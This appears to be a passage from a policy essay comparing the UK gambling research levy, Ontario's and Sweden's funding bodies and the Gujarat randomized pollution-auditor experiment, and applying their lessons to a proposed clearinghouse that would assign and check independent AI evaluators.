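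Both sides have a good argument. UKRI says that a small number of researchers account for many British gambling studies. If it gives grants to whoever has the best record, it will reward people who did well under the old system. Holman and Bruner's simulation showed how merit-based public grants can prolong a company's influence. But a five-year ban would have excluded anyone funded in 2025 until 2030, when the programme's current budget ends, so the people with the most experience would have missed the whole budget period.

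A narrower rule might deal with most of the problem. UKRI could let these researchers compete for grants but keep them off the panels that choose topics and winners. The field would keep its experienced staff, and newcomers would have more say over what it studies.

### Activists and weak projects

Other critics think the levy has gone too far in the opposite direction. *The anti-gambling slush fund* (2026), a blog post, argues that the money has gone to "spongers and activists". Its examples include reviews of intersectionality in gambling harm (£48,670), menstrual change and gambling (£51,092), harm in ethnic and faith minorities (£50,420) and gambling's "spatial footprint" (£51,088). Together these four reviews cost about £201,000, or 1% of UKRI's average annual budget for gambling research.

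Titles are weak evidence of quality, but the post also includes quotes from proposals. According to one, almost half of adults had gambled in the past four weeks and around 40% in the past year. This is impossible, because everyone who gambled in the past four weeks also gambled in the past year. A reviewer should have noticed the mistake, though one bad sentence doesn't show that the project is worthless.

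The post also complains that an expert on suicide who leads one project has never published on gambling, and that an economist who leads another began studying it only in 2024. A field trying to depend less on a small group of researchers will need people like this. UKRI can't satisfy both the blog post, which objects to researchers with too little history in the field, and Prochaska and Cassidy, who worry about those with too much.

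The charge about activists is partly true of the levy as a whole. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the health department's prevention fund for England now includes 40 charities and groups. Among them are Gambling with Lives, which was founded by bereaved families and campaigns for tighter regulation, and Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites. But this money comes from the levy's prevention share and doesn't pay for research.

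Campaigners can also have an interest in the results of research. Someone who has spent years calling for a ban on gambling advertising may find it hard to report that advertising does little harm. UKRI (2026) therefore asks researchers to declare any active part in advocacy or campaigning, paid or unpaid, as well as financial ties to gambling. Neither automatically excludes a researcher. Treating the two alike on a form is sensible, although a bookmaker has far more money than a charity to spend on influencing a field.

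### Topics under the levy

It is too early to tell whether the levy has changed what researchers study. By August 2026, UKRI had listed a research centre, 19 partnerships, several fellowships and 32 short reviews of existing evidence. Judging by the titles, about six of the reviews concern marketing, companies' conduct, the location of gambling premises or policies for the whole population. About a dozen concern particular groups, such as older or neurodivergent gamblers, or how to treat them.

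The partnerships include work on local licensing and on "structural drivers" of harm. Philip Newall, who led the letter about evidence on gambling advertising, runs a partnership on preventing harm across the population. Critics of the industry can evidently get levy money. The reviews have 27 different leaders, so the money isn't going only to a handful of people.

None of this shows a change, because nobody has sorted older projects in the same way. The reviews summarise existing research, much of it from the voluntary system, and the partnerships are mostly preparing for larger projects. UKRI expects to offer its main research grants in April 2027 for three-year projects, so many results won't appear until 2030. According to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026), the government promised an annual report on how it spends the levy, with the first due in summer 2026. These reports could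 help show whether research has changed if they list topics as well as total spending.

Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because UKRI plans to balance the topics it funds and says it will cover both "individual and structural issues". If studies of gambling products double, it could be because researchers no longer depend on industry money or because UKRI asked for more such studies. To separate these explanations, UKRI could publish the topics of all applications, including rejected ones.

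### Ontario's longer record

The Canadian province of Ontario took 2% of slot machine revenue from most of its casinos to pay for research, prevention and treatment. From 2000 to 2013 an independent body, the Ontario Problem Gambling Research Centre, distributed the research money and was the largest funder of research on problem gambling. The casinos had to pay and didn't pick the researchers.

Yet critics said the centre's programme focused too much on the psychology of individual problem gamblers and too little on social and economic causes. Critics made much the same complaint about voluntary funding in Britain. GREO, which reports the criticism of the centre, is the same centre under a later name, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

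Ontario's experience is evidence that a levy alone doesn't broaden a field. The applicants, the experts who judged them and the centre's name all directed attention to problem gambling. The case doesn't show that industry money is harmless, because the province also had an interest in gambling revenue through its state-owned operator.

Sweden is similar. Svenska Spel, the state gambling operator, funds research grants, and an independent council of academics and health officials awards them. No one from the industry sits on the council, but its remit is gambling addiction, so the research mostly concerns people who already have problems. The Public Health Agency, which has a mandate to prevent such problems, funds a long-running study of gambling and health across the population. In both countries, the fund's stated purpose seems to have influenced the research topics at least as much as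 the committee's membership did.

Public funding brought Ontario another risk, because a government can end an independent programme without objecting to any of its findings. In 2013 the research money moved into a general fund for health research, and in 2019 the provincial government abolished that fund, including GREO's share.

### The Gujarat experiment

Research grants allow a lot of freedom in choosing questions. Auditing is a simpler case, because the auditor has a set question to answer. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick one who will give the answer it wants. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to a clear precedent in audits of companies' environmental and social claims, and warns that AI audits could develop the same problem.

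Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a private auditor and paid a fee the two had agreed on, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

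Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the team assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent universities then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

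Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the true emissions were often above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the central pool paid them. This is strong evidence that the new system worked by changing auditors' incentives, and not only by attracting more honest auditors.

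When the team measured emissions itself at the end, pollution at the treated plants had also fallen by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a typical treated plant cleaner than about 58% of the control plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face action from the regulator once it received accurate reports. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

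The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, and central payment removed the plants' power over the fee. Repeat measurements made it possible to detect false reports. The fixed fee was also meant to cover the cost of proper measurement, so some auditors may have done better work because they could afford to.

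The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other parts, but this delay doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, because by then the auditors also knew that the checks were real. To separate the effects, researchers would need several groups of plants, some with random assignment alone, some with checks alone and so on. Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone who copies only the cheapest part can't assume it will produce the same results.

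### A clearinghouse for AI evaluation

AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators, even when the evaluators refuse payment. In late September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them.

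Both writers work in auditing, and Desai's company sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring them business. But the Gujarat experiment supports their argument. When customers want a favourable report, competition between auditors can reward leniency.

The day before the accord, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh published a more detailed remedy, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They propose a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards and help new ones enter the market. AI companies that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign an auditor to each audit. This table shows how the parts of the Gujarat package might carry over.

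| Gujarat | Purpose | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company can't choose a lenient auditor | The clearinghouse draws lots among qualified evaluators |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Pay doesn't depend on the findings | Companies pay the clearinghouse, which pays evaluators |
| Repeat measurements | A false report may come to light | A second team reruns some of the tests |
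| Bonus for accuracy | Careful work earns more | Difficult, because many tests have no agreed right answer |

Central assignment would make even unpaid evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Transluce, for example, needs OpenAI's agreement for its next assessment of the company. If a clearinghouse chose the next evaluator instead, a harsh or mild report would not affect Transluce's chances of being chosen.

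The biggest difference from Gujarat is that AI companies could choose not to join, whereas the law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit. If two of ten AI companies had serious safety problems, knew it and didn't join, the clearinghouse could audit the other eight perfectly and find nothing alarming. An optional scheme would still be useful if customers, insurers or governments came to distrust companies outside it, but that pressure would have to come from outside the scheme.

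### Too few evaluators

Choosing evaluators by lot works only if there are several qualified ones to draw from. In 2024, *Ecosystem requirements*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, described a "substantial gap" between the supply of and demand for experts in responsible AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that doubts remain about the state of the science as well as the independence of the field.

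Suppose twelve organisations are accredited, but only three can examine a training run, and one of those has just hired two people from the company being audited. The clearinghouse would then be choosing between two evaluators, and the company could easily guess which it would get. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls. Neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything, so the pool for any one task is smaller than the list of accredited firms.

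Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan to fund new firms would help, but training takes time. Strict accreditation could make the shortage worse at first, and lenient accreditation would let in the careless auditors it is supposed to exclude. The clearinghouse could start with tasks several groups can already do, such as testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and add harder ones later.

Repeating a test takes less expertise than designing an evaluation, so it may be affordable even with a small pool. If an evaluator misreports 5 of 50 test results and a second team reruns 10 chosen at random, the second team has a 69% chance of checking at least one of the false ones. Rerunning works best for tests with a definite score on a fixed version of a model. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive, so their disagreement would not prove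 that either had been careless.

### Access without a veto

Even when a central body chooses the auditor, a company that can withhold records or decide which staff the auditor may speak to keeps much of the influence it has under the current agreements. If the scheme is optional, the company could also threaten to leave over a request it dislikes.

European rules partly solve this. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access to test them. But testing a model is only part of an audit. To find out whether staff switched off a monitoring system, for example, an evaluator also needs the company's internal records.

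Another route is to follow France's gambling law, which requires companies to give records to a regulator that decides who may study them. For AI this would create a serious security risk, because one leak could expose several companies' secrets. Auditors could instead read the records on each company's premises, under terms the clearinghouse sets. Access would also need a clear purpose. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of making sure that companies' promised access produces useful results.

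### The government's own interests

The clearinghouse would take power from companies and give much of it to the federal government, which has its own interests. The government buys AI systems, wants American companies to succeed and may not want to publicise a danger it failed to prevent.

The US government's record on openness is not encouraging. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies that had revealed few details of how they test frontier models. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for dangerous abilities can help people evade it. But if the framework is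 secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

Garcia and Siegel Singh anticipate some of this. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and will expose them to more partisan influence. They propose that private auditors do the technical work while Congress makes sure that agencies can oversee them. But the clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign their work, so an administration that controlled it could favour friendly companies without changing any reports.

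Assigning auditors by lottery would protect against this better than a promise to be neutral. An official who doesn't choose the auditor can't offer a company a lenient one or threaten it with a hostile one, and anyone can check afterwards whether the draw was fair. The law could also fix the clearinghouse's funding for several years, so that a government would find it harder to abolish the clearinghouse as abruptly as Ontario abolished its research fund.

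### Capture of the central body

Companies could gain influence over the clearinghouse itself. In NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, commenters worried that companies can capture the auditors they hire. A central body removes that tie but gives companies a single organisation to lobby. If five companies each pay it $20 million a year and can leave when they like, two of them together can threaten to withdraw 40% of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and this is the main advantage of Britain's system over an optional fee.

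A pooled fund can also lose its independence without anyone planning it. The independent Meridian Institute originally managed the AI Safety Fund, an arrangement that Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites as a precedent. The companies' own association later replaced the institute. The founders of a clearinghouse could prevent this by naming a successor manager in advance and barring industry bodies from the role.

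Established auditors may try to capture it as well. They know the subject best, so they would probably help write the accreditation rules and could set requirements that a small new laboratory can't afford. Desai warns that an expensive process would also shut out smaller AI developers. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals would make it easier to tell a necessary standard from a barrier to competition.

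These protections don't determine what the auditors look for. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against limits already set in law, but no comparable limits exist for AI. If the clearinghouse examined only catastrophic risks, it could assign every audit fairly and still never find out whether a chatbot makes its users dependent on it. New Zealand's gambling law deals with a similar problem by requiring the health ministry's programme to take a public health approach. Congress could likewise require the clearinghouse to cover harm to ordinary users, and to take some of its questions from people who don't build or evaluate AI models.
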